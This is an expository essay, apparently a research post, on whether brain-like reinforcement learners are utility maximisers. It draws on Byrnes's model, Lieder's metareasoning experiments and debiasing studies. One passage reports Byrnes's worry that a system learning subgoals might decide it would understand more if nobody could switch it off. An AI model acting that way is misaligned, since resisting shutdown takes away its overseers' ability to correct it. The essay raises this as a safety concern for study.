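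Byrnes also doubts that brains add up rewards as the formula does. He thinks they do something closer to replacement, where the learner corrects V(now) towards *r* if the steering subsystem supplies *r*, and towards V(next) if it doesn't. In his example, he stubs his toe and it hurts for 20 seconds one time and 40 another. A sum would make the 40-second pain twice as bad, but five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. In a game of Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two methods give the same result apart from discounting.

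The learned values then guide what the person thinks next. When the cortex produces a thought, perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors estimate how the steering subsystem will react to it. One predicts a sweet taste, another tears, another goosebumps, and one predicts the thought's overall value. The steering subsystem can accept this last estimate, or override it using the other predictions or its own information, such as pain. If the resulting value is good, the thought stays and can start to control the muscles; otherwise the brain drops it and produces another. Much of decision-making therefore consists of comparing thoughts one after another, such as the thought of going to the gym and then the thought of going to the café.

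Plans and habits of thought acquire value in the same way as actions, since all of them are thoughts while they are active. Byrnes once ate a slice of Swedish princess cake that was better than he had viscerally expected. Afterwards the idea of eating it had a high value. Thoughts that tend to lead to eating it, such as a plan to order a slice, also gained value, but less. The chain can be much longer. A way of brainstorming might gain value because it helps to prove theorems, which helps to debug code, and so on until the last step satisfies an innate drive.

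A reader of the cake example objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the idea of eating it far more than looking up the nearest cash machine would, yet people do sometimes go and find the cash machine. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish fantasies from workable plans, because we can tell them apart, and that the learner would discover early in life that plans are more rewarding. He called his answer slightly vague and didn't say what the signal is.

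### One outcome with two learned values

A learner of this kind is not a utility maximiser by default. Suppose it has to choose a treatment for 100 patients. Treatment A will save 90, and the other 10 will die. In the learner's past, thoughts of people being saved have usually come before relief and praise, and thoughts of people being lost before grief. It has never had a reason to connect the description "90 will be saved" with the description "10 will be lost".

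| Thought | Learned value |
|---|---|
| "Treatment A: 90 of 100 are saved" | 8 |
| "Treatment B" (always described in the same words) | 5 |
| "Treatment A: 10 of 100 are lost" | 3 |

If a doctor describes treatment A by its survivors, the learner values the thought of A at 8 and the thought of B at 5, so it chooses A. If the doctor describes A by its deaths, the value of A is 3, so the learner chooses B. Both times it picks the thought with the highest learned value. But no utility function over outcomes can account for both choices, because it has to give A a single number, and that number can't be both higher and lower than B's.

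The learner is also open to a money pump. Suppose it has ordered treatment A from a supplier who charges a small fee for changing orders. The supplier mentions the ten deaths, and the learner pays to switch to B. The supplier then mentions the ninety survivors, and the learner pays to switch back. It now has its original order and has paid two fees.

We could still say that the learner maximises something if we counted "A, described by its survivors" and "A, described by its deaths" as different outcomes, but this is the kind of redescription that Broome warned about. Even then, the function would change with every new experience of relief or grief. The learner also compares only the thoughts that occur to it, so if it never thinks of a treatment C, C's value has no effect on its choice. It could learn to describe every option both ways before choosing, but nothing in its source code makes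 it do so.

Byrnes gives a similar example in which the preferences form a full cycle. Someone wins a prize and can have five lovely plates, five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones, or five plates that are just OK. They might choose the larger set over the five lovely plates because it has more plates. They might choose the OK plates over the larger set because they are nicer on average. But they choose the lovely plates over the OK ones. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run this exact experiment, and he bases his guess on a related one. A commenter objected that the larger set is plainly better than the OK plates, since it contains five lovely ones. Byrnes replied that many people wouldn't think of splitting the set, especially if the ugly plates were cracked and mixed in with the rest, and would be evaluating the thought of a chipped set of fifteen.

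The state of the body can have the same effect. If you feel sick today, ordering a cake for next week seems unappealing, even though you know you will be well when you eat it. A utility function can account for nausea if the outcome is eating cake while nauseous, but here the outcome is the same whether you order today or tomorrow.

Byrnes argues that the learner doesn't maximise its total future reward. He has never taken cocaine, and the thought of taking it has little appeal for him, although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings. His world-model contains the right prediction, but his learned values respond much more to first-hand experience than to reading about neuroscience. Because these values determine what the learner does, it can pass up a plan that it values little, even when it correctly predicts that the plan would bring a lot of reward.

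### Dopamine and planning

The best-known evidence that brains use something like the temporal-difference rule comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that got fruit juice shortly after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. After training they fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped when the juice didn't come. The rule predicts this. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey fully expects it, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice comes and 0 − 1 = −1 when it doesn't.

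Later findings suggest that the brain has many such signals, not all of them about things like juice. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a writer who had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, describes young songbirds that memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. The reward depends on a comparison inside the bird's head, as it would in Byrnes's model. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the brain area where the flies learn associations.

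Researchers dispute whether dopamine carries exactly this error. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule by which the animal works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. The argument about the two treatments doesn't depend on which rule is right, because under either one the learner could learn to associate "saved" and "lost" with different things.

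Byrnes also holds that the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward and evaluates plans using a learned model of the world. He means this in a minimal sense that is hard to deny. For example, a child who has touched a hot stove thinks of touching it as bad, and uses what she knows about the world to avoid it. It is harder to show that animals also simulate alternatives before they choose. As evidence, Byrnes cites a 2007 study of rats in a maze by Johnson and Redish. Activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, suggested that rats at a fork imagined going down one path and then the other. This fits the idea that rats compare plans in sequence, though a recording alone can't prove that the imagined routes decided the choice.

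Another experiment with rats is sometimes taken as evidence of planning, but Byrnes explains it without planning. Researchers taught rats that a lever appeared before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then made them short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went eagerly to the lever before they had tasted the salt water again. A learner with only one stored value for the lever would have kept away, so the rats must have learned something about what the lever predicts. In Byrnes's account, one learned predictor signals that salt is coming, and a hardwired circuit that responds to salt shortage overrides the lever's bad overall value. He thinks rodents rely on the overall value alone for decisions whose consequences are more than a few seconds away.

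In a presentation described in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026), the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav claimed that the brain most likely has only one objective function and may not represent goals explicitly. The first claim doesn't imply that people are utility maximisers, because a single objective can score thoughts as well as outcomes. The second is harder to reconcile with Byrnes, who thinks that innate drives and learned concepts together produce explicit goals, such as getting a slice of cake. Shenhav also said that his laboratory's models of choice work well on constrained tasks but meet fundamental obstacles with ordinary behaviour, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. The evidence from monkeys waiting for juice also comes from a constrained task, so it may not extend to ordinary behaviour.

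### How much of the cortex's content is innate?

Researchers agree that the cortex learns but disagree about whether it also contains useful knowledge from the start. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives what Byrnes calls a caricature of the two camps as of 2026. Computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of his view. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, would probably reject it because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. People who compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained would probably reject it too. According to Byrnes, most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and a veteran of the field told him that it had tired of "nature versus nurture" in the 1990s.

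Newborns seem like an obvious test, because if the cortex starts without content, anything useful they do must come from elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who hold that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also argue that researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. But the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. And by three months, an infant has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from.

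A second argument is that different parts of the cortex seem to run much the same algorithm, with variations in settings and wiring, even though they handle vision, language and planning. Byrnes can't see how to explain this unless each part learned its job from different inputs. *Asterisk* adds a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's view would place complicated innate machinery. The study is weaker evidence about the cortex, because a region with few cell types could still have innate connections between them.

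Byrnes also bases his argument on layers of tiny neurons that appear to combine their inputs at random. If the mixing is random, evolution can't usefully set the next layer's connections in advance, so that layer has to learn. He isn't certain that it is random, and a commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that the argument applies to the cortex. In the comments under *The Short-Term Predictor*, the fourth post in the series, Byrnes mentions a possible exception in fruit flies. Some of their predictor neurons receive both randomly mixed signals and signals that seem to bypass the mixing. A predictor like this could work to some extent from birth and still improve with experience. He says this exception would leave basically everything important in the series intact.

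The same commenter's strongest evidence was that cells in the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids have been sewn shut since birth still respond selectively to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this happens without retinal waves, bursts of activity that spread across the retina before an animal has seen anything. The commenter answered that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex, and that mice with abnormal waves have trouble following moving stripes. So the cortex may learn about lines before birth from patterns the eye generates itself. If so, whether the result is innate depends partly on how the word is defined.

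The commenter eventually granted that a program starting from scratch could reach much the same state as a brain, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. For artificial systems, the dispute may be mainly about how much training they need. The dispute matters more for what we can infer from people. For instance, if evolution gave the human cortex some grasp of quantity, people who learn to see that "90 saved" and "10 lost" are the same result had a head start that a system with random initial settings would lack.

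## How could a system learn to correct its own intuitions?

The learner in the treatment example would stop contradicting itself if it got into the habit of describing every option both ways before choosing. Programmers wouldn't have to write this habit into the code, because a learner can come to value a way of thinking for its results, just as it comes to value the idea of fetching a sweater. The habit has five steps:

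1. The learner notices a cue that its first reaction may be wrong, such as a doctor who mentions only survivors.
2. It holds back that reaction, which is to order treatment A.
3. It runs a slower procedure. If 90 of 100 patients survive, 10 die, so it puts both numbers into one thought, and does the same for treatment B.
4. It acts on the result. The combined thought has one value, so the choice should no longer depend on which number the doctor mentioned.
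5. The outcome raises or lowers the value of the whole sequence. If checking paid off, the learner is more likely to check at the next such cue. If it only wasted time, the learner is less likely to.

The first two steps are harder than they look, because in Byrnes's model no separate process supervises the learner's thoughts. "How many die?" is just another thought. To interrupt the thought of ordering A, which has a value of 8, it has to come up in time and have a higher value at that moment. That will happen only if checking after similar cues has turned out well in the past. Some psychologists likewise argue that people use a learned intuition to detect when they need to think further. If so, the learner corrects one intuition with another, and the second can also fail, for instance when a new doctor words things in an unfamiliar way.

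*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of thinking "better double-check that logic before answering". People have such thoughts explicitly at first, but with repetition the thoughts become faster and more compressed, until people hardly notice them. The post suggests that these automatic responses make up most of our metacognitive skills.

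### Reinforcement learning on thoughts

Byrnes uses the term "RL-on-thoughts" (RL is short for reinforcement learning) for the way rewards shape thoughts as well as actions. He points out that you can lie motionless in bed and have pleasant thoughts, unpleasant thoughts, and ideas that make you reconsider something you thought you knew.

Byrnes argues that no system could invent concepts as well as people do without this ability. He compares trying to understand a subject with trying to win a video game. A player has many possible moves, and each move affects the later ones. Someone studying a subject also has many possible moves, such as asking whether two things are analogous or whether a pattern generalises. In both cases, early hints may suggest that a move was wise, but one finds out for certain only in hindsight. Byrnes thinks the only reliable way to succeed at either is to keep trying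 different things and learn from experience which strategies work. A system that did this would learn which of its own thoughts tend to lead to better understanding.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher whose work Byrnes was criticising, agreed with him on this point and said she was trying to formalise it. Byrnes also considers the ability dangerous by default. A system that learns to pursue subgoals to understand something might work out that it will understand more if nobody can switch it off.

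The analogy with video games makes it plausible that rewards can shape thinking, but it doesn't show how well or how fast. Both depend partly on how feedback reaches a habit of thought. Feedback can take a long route, in which a thought leads to an action, the action to an outcome, and the outcome to a reward. It can also take a short route, in which the thought itself feels satisfying, as when somebody spots a contradiction. The short route is much faster, but it works only if the learner already has some sense of what good thinking is like.

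### What is a calculation worth?

Thinking takes time and effort, so a learner shouldn't check everything. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, builds on a definition that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave in 1991. In plain words:

Value of a computation = (expected value of the choice made after thinking) − (expected value of the choice made without thinking) − (cost of thinking)

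Suppose a learner is offered bets that look alike at first glance. Half are worth 50 on average and the other half −50. Without thinking, it refuses them all and gets 0. If it calculates, at a cost of 5 per bet, it will accept only the good half, so calculating is worth 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20 per bet. If only one bet in twenty is good, calculating is worth 0.05 × 50 − 5 = −2.5, and the learner does better to refuse without thinking. The value of calculating depends on how likely it is to change the choice and how much the change would be worth.

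Most thinking takes several steps, so the learner also has to decide what to think about next and when to stop. Lieder treats this as a decision problem. The situation is what the learner currently believes, and the available actions are all the computations it could perform, plus ending deliberation. Each computation carries a penalty and may change the learner's beliefs. Ending deliberation brings the expected value of the option that then looks best.

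Lieder notes that the shortcut of looking only one computation ahead, and stopping when no single step is worth the effort, leads to too little deliberation when later steps add more than earlier ones. Suppose a calculation consists of halving one number, halving another, and subtracting. The first halving can't change the choice by itself, so a learner using the shortcut would count only the effort it takes and never begin.

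Working out the exact value of thinking would itself take thinking, whose value would also have to be worked out, and so on without end. A learner can avoid this regress by estimating the value of a calculation from how well similar calculations have turned out before.

### Learning to take good bets

The illustration below uses made-up numbers and assumes that utility is linear in money, so $200 is worth twice as much as $100. It measures effort in the same units.

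A learner refuses every 50/50 bet to win $200 or lose $100, because the thought of losing $100 puts it off. Each bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, so its regret is 50 per bet. Suppose that it sometimes calculates instead, which costs 5 in effort, and then accepts. This brings 50 − 5 = 45 on average. If the learned value of calculating starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, its average after *n* bets is

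45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which is about 29 after 10 bets and 40 after 20. Refusing has a value of 0, so the learner comes to prefer calculating. Over 100 such bets it can expect to win $5,000. It would lose money overall only if it won 33 bets or fewer, and the chance of that is about 0.04 percent.

Single bets vary widely around these averages. After subtracting effort, each bet brings either 195 or −105, so one loss at the start lowers the estimated value of calculating from 0 to −10.5. A learner that always used the procedure with the higher estimate would then go back to refusing and, since refusing always brings 0, would never discover its mistake. An experienced learner could make the same mistake, because four losses in a row lower the estimate from 45 to about −7, and the chance of such a run somewhere in 100 bets is about 97 percent.

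The learner therefore has to keep trying procedures that currently look bad, or change its values more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, four losses would lower a value only slightly, but the average value would take about 105 bets to reach 29. People may face the same trade-off. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) measured how people adapt the amount they plan to the costs and benefits of planning, and identifies high learning rates as one possible reason some adapt badly.

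If the bets are instead to win $100 or lose $200, the learner's intuition is to refuse, and the calculation gives the same answer, so the learner gains nothing by calculating and loses 5. The learned value of calculating falls to about −3.3 after 10 bets and −4.4 after 20, and the learner stops calculating. A learner that meets both kinds of bet but has only one learned value for calculating will tend to always calculate if more than a tenth of the bets are good ones, and never calculate otherwise.

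The learner can do better by paying attention to a cue, such as whether the possible win is bigger than the possible loss. But it can then soon stop calculating expected values, because the rule "accept if the win is bigger" gives the right answer for every 50/50 bet and takes almost no effort, so rewards will favour it. The learner then chooses exactly as a maximiser would until somebody offers it a 20 percent chance of winning $200 and an 80 percent chance of losing $100. It accepts, although the bet's expected value is 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −40 dollars.

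Small mistakes can also persist because thinking takes effort. Suppose the supplier in the treatment example charges 2 for each change of order, and checking takes effort equivalent to 5. Checking isn't worth it to avoid one fee, so the learner may go on paying. If the learner remembered the answer, checking once would be worthwhile because it would save 2 on every later change. But to learn this, the learner has to credit the check with the later savings as well as the first.

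### How people might learn which strategy to use

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, propose that people learn in roughly this way. Their theory is about choosing between whole strategies, such as calculating expected values or considering only the most likely outcome. For each strategy, the learner estimates

Value of using the strategy = (predicted reward) − (value of a second) × (predicted number of seconds)

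It makes both predictions from features of the problem that it can see in advance, such as the number of options or the size of the stakes, and learns from experience how much weight to give each feature. A second is worth what the learner could earn by spending it on something else, which it estimates from its recent earnings.

The theory also deals with the unlucky first bet by having the learner track how uncertain each prediction is. Before choosing, the learner randomly draws a plausible value for each strategy from the range its experience allows, then uses the strategy with the highest value. A rarely tried strategy has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest value even after a bad start.

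Most earlier theories held that people learn which strategy works best on average. Lieder tested this by teaching 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick if the list is short or nearly in order already, but very slow if it is long and in reverse order. Merge sort takes about the same time however jumbled the list is. The participants practised on 11 lists and then chose a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices.

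Cocktail sort had been faster for most of the practice lists, so anyone who had only learned which method was better on average would have picked it every time. The participants chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was better. They chose it for only 30 percent of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27 percent of the short ones, where it was worse. Eighty-three percent of participants chose merge sort more often when it was better than when it wasn't, compared with the 70.5 percent predicted by simulations of the theory.

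A machine can use the same method. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) report in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* that it outperformed existing methods at choosing sorting algorithms.

### Learning to think less, and to think more

In other experiments, Lieder tested whether people adjust how much they think. Participants chose between gambles whose payoffs stayed hidden until they clicked on them, so the number of clicks was a rough measure of deliberation. The strategies in his simulations included calculating the expected value of every gamble and choosing the highest.

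One experiment gave 100 people decisions in which deliberation wasted time. They had four minutes per block to win as many points as they could, and could skip any problem. In a quarter of the problems every payoff was about 1,000 points, and in another quarter every payoff was about −1,000. In the rest, payoffs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000 or from −10 to 10. The best strategy was to pick at random when every payoff was about 1,000 and skip everything else, because even in a high-stakes problem, the time needed to choose carefully was better used to collect another easy 1,000. Between the first and last blocks, the share of problems in which people looked at any payoff fell from 37 to 19 percent. They earned more points per second, while their average reward per decision didn't change significantly.

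They might have become bored, so Lieder ran another experiment in which people needed to think more. At first, half the problems had payoffs of up to 100 points and half had payoffs of up to 10, which made the small ones hardly worth the time. Then problems in which every gamble lost 90 to 100 points replaced the large ones, so people could only win points in the small ones. Among the 144 participants who passed an attention check, the share of small problems they looked into rose from 49 to 59 percent, and the average number of payoffs they looked at in each rose from 5.0 to 6.4. In the problems where they could only lose, that average fell from 3.0 to 2.5, and boredom wouldn't produce both changes.

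Their overall score is weaker evidence. It improved from −2.00 to −1.16 points per second, but they couldn't skip the losing problems, so playing more slowly would alone have reduced their losses per second. They slowed from about 13 decisions a minute to 8. Better choices also contributed, since the average reward from a small problem rose from 1.93 to 2.42 points.

A further experiment mixed two kinds of problem that called for different strategies. A hundred people played a banker and each chose 100 times which of two companies should get a loan, using ratings of known reliability. Following only the most reliable rating was the right strategy in half the choices, and adding up all the ratings, weighted by reliability, was right in the other half. The two strategies disagreed every time, so anyone who stuck to one would have been right half the time. Participants were right 76 percent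 of the time overall, improving from 70 percent in the first ten choices to 80 percent in the last ten.

Lieder acknowledges that people may have used one strategy that works for both kinds of problem. For example, a banker who weighted each rating by the strength of its evidence would let one rating that is 90 percent reliable outweigh five that are 55 percent reliable, but would also let several good ratings outweigh one. People also made the right first choice 73 percent of the time, so they must already have had much of their skill.

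Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had people make 168 investment choices in an environment where the same strategy was always best, and the participants gradually came to favour it. Lieder found that a simpler model, which learned only how well each strategy worked on average, fitted these results better than his own. This may be because features of the individual problem are of little use when the best strategy never changes. People may learn in both ways.

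### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The participants in these experiments knew what to maximise because the experimenters had told them how the points worked. A brain-like system has only its reward function and the values it has learned. Suppose the learner with the $200 bets has a reward function that weights losses twice as heavily as equal gains. A win brings a reward of 200 and a loss brings −200, which average to 0, so calculating and then accepting brings −5 on average. With enough experience, this learner will go back to refusing.

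If the same learner doesn't look at its winnings until it has made 100 bets, it will see a gain in all but about 0.04 percent of cases, and it will learn to accept the bets from the same reward function. Refusing was a mistake if only the final balance matters, but perhaps not if the pain of each loss matters too. The learning mechanism can't settle which is right, because it makes the learner better at getting whatever reward arrives, when it arrives, and that may or may not be what a given utility function ranks highest.

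Reinforcement learning on thoughts can also teach bad habits. If working out that ten patients will die always brings grief, and the learner never finds out how many did die, it may learn to avoid the calculation.

### Rare, late and misleading feedback

Good feedback may also come too rarely. Suppose one decision in a thousand hides a mistake that reduces reward by 10,000, and checking for it reduces reward by 5. Checking prevents an average loss of 10 per decision. But the learner can go hundreds of decisions seeing only the loss of 5, so the learned value of checking sinks towards −5 and the learner stops checking. The mechanism works best for mistakes that are frequent and soon punished.

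Lieder and his colleagues tested how misleading feedback affected 304 people who planned routes between six cities. Each flight made or lost a known amount of money, and most problems required four flights. For one group, planning further ahead always paid more, and only those who planned the whole route made a profit. For the other group, the experimenters lowered the payoffs in half the problems, so that even a perfect planner lost at least $10, and raised them in the rest, so that even the most short-sighted planner gained at least $10. The best routes stayed the same, but a profit no longer meant that someone had planned well.

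With four flights to go, people with informative payoffs planned 2.96 flights ahead on average, and the others planned 2.65. Only the group with informative payoffs improved significantly during the experiment, though this doesn't by itself prove that the groups learned at different rates.

If the environment gives poor feedback, a teacher can supply better feedback about the thinking itself. In a follow-up with 324 people and uninformative payoffs, half the participants had to wait 7 × (2ᵏ − 1) seconds after every poorly planned route, where *k* is the number of flights they had failed to plan ahead. Someone who planned only one flight of a three-flight trip waited 7 × (4 − 1) = 21 seconds. The other half always waited 8 seconds. The group with informative waits did better in training. In the last four problems, which had no waits, its advantage narrowly missed statistical significance (p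 = 0.063), so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the benefit lasts.

Learners may also give themselves feedback. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) reports that some people, though apparently not all, seem to learn from self-generated "pseudo-rewards" when their thinking turns up valuable information. In the bet example, the learner could credit calculating with the expected 50 instead of waiting to see whether it wins. The value of calculating would then rise smoothly to 45, and a run of losses couldn't bring it down. But this works only if the learner already trusts its arithmetic, and it will reward any errors it makes there.

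### Where do the strategies come from?

The bet example assumed that the learner already knew how to calculate an expected value. People gambled for thousands of years before mathematicians worked out how to do this in the seventeenth century, so a single learner is unlikely to discover it from its own wins and losses. Perhaps people learn such methods mostly from culture and instruction, and rewards only determine when they use them.

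In his sorting experiment, Lieder taught people both methods step by step, on a screen that allowed only correct moves, so they had to learn only when to use each. In his simulation of how children learn to add, the simulated children begin with a method that parents teach, counting out both numbers. They later prefer quicker methods, such as counting up from the larger number, and finally rely on memory. But the program contained the quicker methods from the start, and the simulated children only had to try them. Lieder leaves the discovery of new strategies to future work.

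After trying the method of counting up from the larger number, the simulated children still needed more than 1,000 problems to use it consistently. A teacher can speed this up without explaining anything. Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins found that children who had recently discovered the method extended it to other problems much faster if they got problems like 4 + 25, where it saves the most counting. Lieder's simulation reproduced this effect. Instruction may therefore help partly by giving learners problems where the better strategy has an obvious advantage.

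People sometimes discover planning strategies for themselves, and He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, designed an experiment to observe this. Models that learned how to plan from rewards explained the discoveries better than other learning mechanisms did, but the models discovered strategies more slowly than people. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, added pseudo-rewards, a subjective cost of effort, and a way to learn the value of acting without further planning. All three helped, but a gap remained between the models and people. People presumably came to the task with years of schooling and practice at other kinds of planning, which may explain part of the gap. If so, a system that started from scratch would need either equivalent preparation or much more experience.

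This bears on a more general objection to Lieder's approach. He calls a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. Critics have pointed out that theorists who take this approach usually work out which mechanism would be best and then assume that evolution, development and learning have produced it, without saying how. To find the best mechanism, a learner needs to know what its environment is like, and it may never have enough experience to be sure, especially if the environment keeps changing.

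The theory of strategy selection answers part of this objection, since it describes a learning process precisely enough to run on a computer. But Lieder chose by hand the strategies, the starting beliefs and the features of each problem that the simulated learners could see. He suggests that a neural network could learn the features instead. It is also unclear how many people learn this way. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* compared 86 models of how people learn to plan. A model that adjusts its planning based on the resulting rewards reproduced the main patterns, including a shift towards more far-sighted planning. But for a high proportion of the participants, the best-fitting model doesn't learn.

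## Do people learn to choose more like utility maximisers?

Doctors are trained to make treatment decisions, but they can contradict themselves like the learner that had two values for one treatment. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that physicians' preferences between treatments reversed when they saw mortality rates instead of survival rates, just as untrained patients' preferences did. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites this among several signs that expertise protects people from bias only narrowly. Weather forecasters, for example, give accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge.

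People are the best available example of a brain-like learner, so it matters how experience and teaching change their choices. Someone might make fewer errors on the task she practised, improve on other tasks too, or end up with choices that all fit one utility function. Only the last would make her an approximate utility maximiser over a wide range of situations. A doctor who learned to convert every survival rate into a death rate would stop making inconsistent choices about treatments, but he might still make them about his pension.

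### Trading and the endowment effect

Many people ask more for something they own than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Suppose someone would pay at most $3 for a mug but, once she has one, won't sell it for less than $6. Offered a trade between the mug and $4, she will keep whichever she already has. A single utility function over mugs and money can't explain such a large gap, because owning one cheap mug hardly changes what a few dollars are worth to her.

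She can't be money-pumped, because she refuses both trades, but she also misses trades that would have left her better off. If an experimenter hands out mugs and pens at random to 100 people, half of whom prefer mugs, about 50 will start with the item they like less. They should all want to swap, but if the endowment effect is strong, many will keep what they have.

The economist John List looked for the endowment effect among people who trade for pleasure or profit. In his early experiments, those who made six or more trades a month, typically over several years, showed no significant effect. But people who get less attached to their belongings may be more likely to take up trading, so this comparison can't show that trading made the difference. List dealt with this problem in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011) by giving people market experience himself. The results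 supported the idea that experience alone can eliminate the effect.

It is less clear how trading does this. Traders may learn to value a possession at its resale price, which is the same whether they are buying or selling. If so, they have learned a rule that works only for things with a market price, and it wouldn't help them decide whether to leave a job or a house they have grown used to.

Other inconsistencies seem to survive in markets. In 2002 List reported that adding items to a set of sports cards made professional dealers value it less, a "more is less" pattern like the one Byrnes expects with the plates. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that an arbitrary number could still influence the values people stated for a good in repeated markets. One possible reason is a lack of feedback. If an irrelevant number pushes up a buyer's bid, she never finds out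 what she would have bid without it, so she can't learn from the mistake.

### Teaching people about their biases

A teacher can supply the feedback that a market leaves out. Morewedge and colleagues tried this in two experiments with people they recruited in Pittsburgh. In the first, 243 people completed a laboratory session in which they either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. Both covered the same errors:

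- confirmation bias, which is looking for and interpreting evidence in a way that supports what one already believes
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better
- the bias blind spot, which is thinking oneself less biased than one's peers.

The second experiment, with 238 people, used a different game and video. These covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number seen), judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, and assuming that other people think and feel as one does.

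The video explained the errors, gave examples and suggested remedies. The game made players commit the errors first, by having them make decisions on limited evidence while they searched for a missing neighbour. At the end of each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems. Everybody took a test before training, another straight afterwards and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The table shows how far the average bias score fell from its starting level.

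| Training | Straight afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before. About a fifth of the participants dropped out before the last test. Some of the researchers had helped make the games, although independent analysts checked the results. The comparison between game and video is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. The game worked better overall, perhaps because of the practice and feedback, but it took twice as long.

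Straight after training in the first experiment, the video's viewers were better at recognising biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 to the players' 59. But the viewers committed more of the biases themselves. Recognising an error therefore seems to be different from having the habit of correcting it, as one would expect if people acquire the habit by using it and seeing that it helps.

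Morewedge and colleagues also found that players improved on kinds of problem they hadn't practised. The tests covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the game taught three of them. Straight after training, the effect size was 0.78 for the forms it taught and 0.79 for the others. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Two months later the effect sizes were 0.24 and 0.65, but the difference wasn't significant once the researchers took people's starting scores into account.

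Results pooled across many trials are more modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured how likely people were to show biases, training improved scores by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60 percent of untrained ones. Even this may overstate the benefit, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

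*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about this review by two of its authors, reports that games beat lectures, which fits the Pittsburgh results, and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. But confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". The post's writers think it must be possible to change, but they are less confident that they know how. Morewedge and colleagues, however, found a large immediate reduction in confirmation bias among players of their game. That game may be unusually good, or the missing control group may have made it look better than it was.

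### Decisions without a reminder

People tested right after a lesson on bias have good reason to watch for it, but ordinary decisions come with no such reminder. In early research, training reliably improved reasoning in specific domains but often failed to carry over to new problems. The exceptions were extensive training, such as a statistics course, and cases where people knew they were being tested.

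Some early results were more encouraging. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that teaching people abstract statistical rules affected how they reasoned about a wide variety of subjects. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, studied the cost-benefit rules of economics, such as ignoring money that one can't get back. Someone who has paid $12 for a film and isn't enjoying it has lost the $12 whether she stays or leaves, so it shouldn't affect her choice. They studied people with extensive formal training in such rules, and also gave brief training to randomly chosen beginners. Training affected both groups' reasoning and reported behaviour. However, self-reports are weaker evidence than observed choices, because someone who has learned the rule also knows which answer will make her look sensible.

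Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore tested people who did not know that anyone was measuring their bias. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students a free session with the detective game. Around the same time, the students solved a business case in a regular class, and a different teacher presented the case without linking it to the game.

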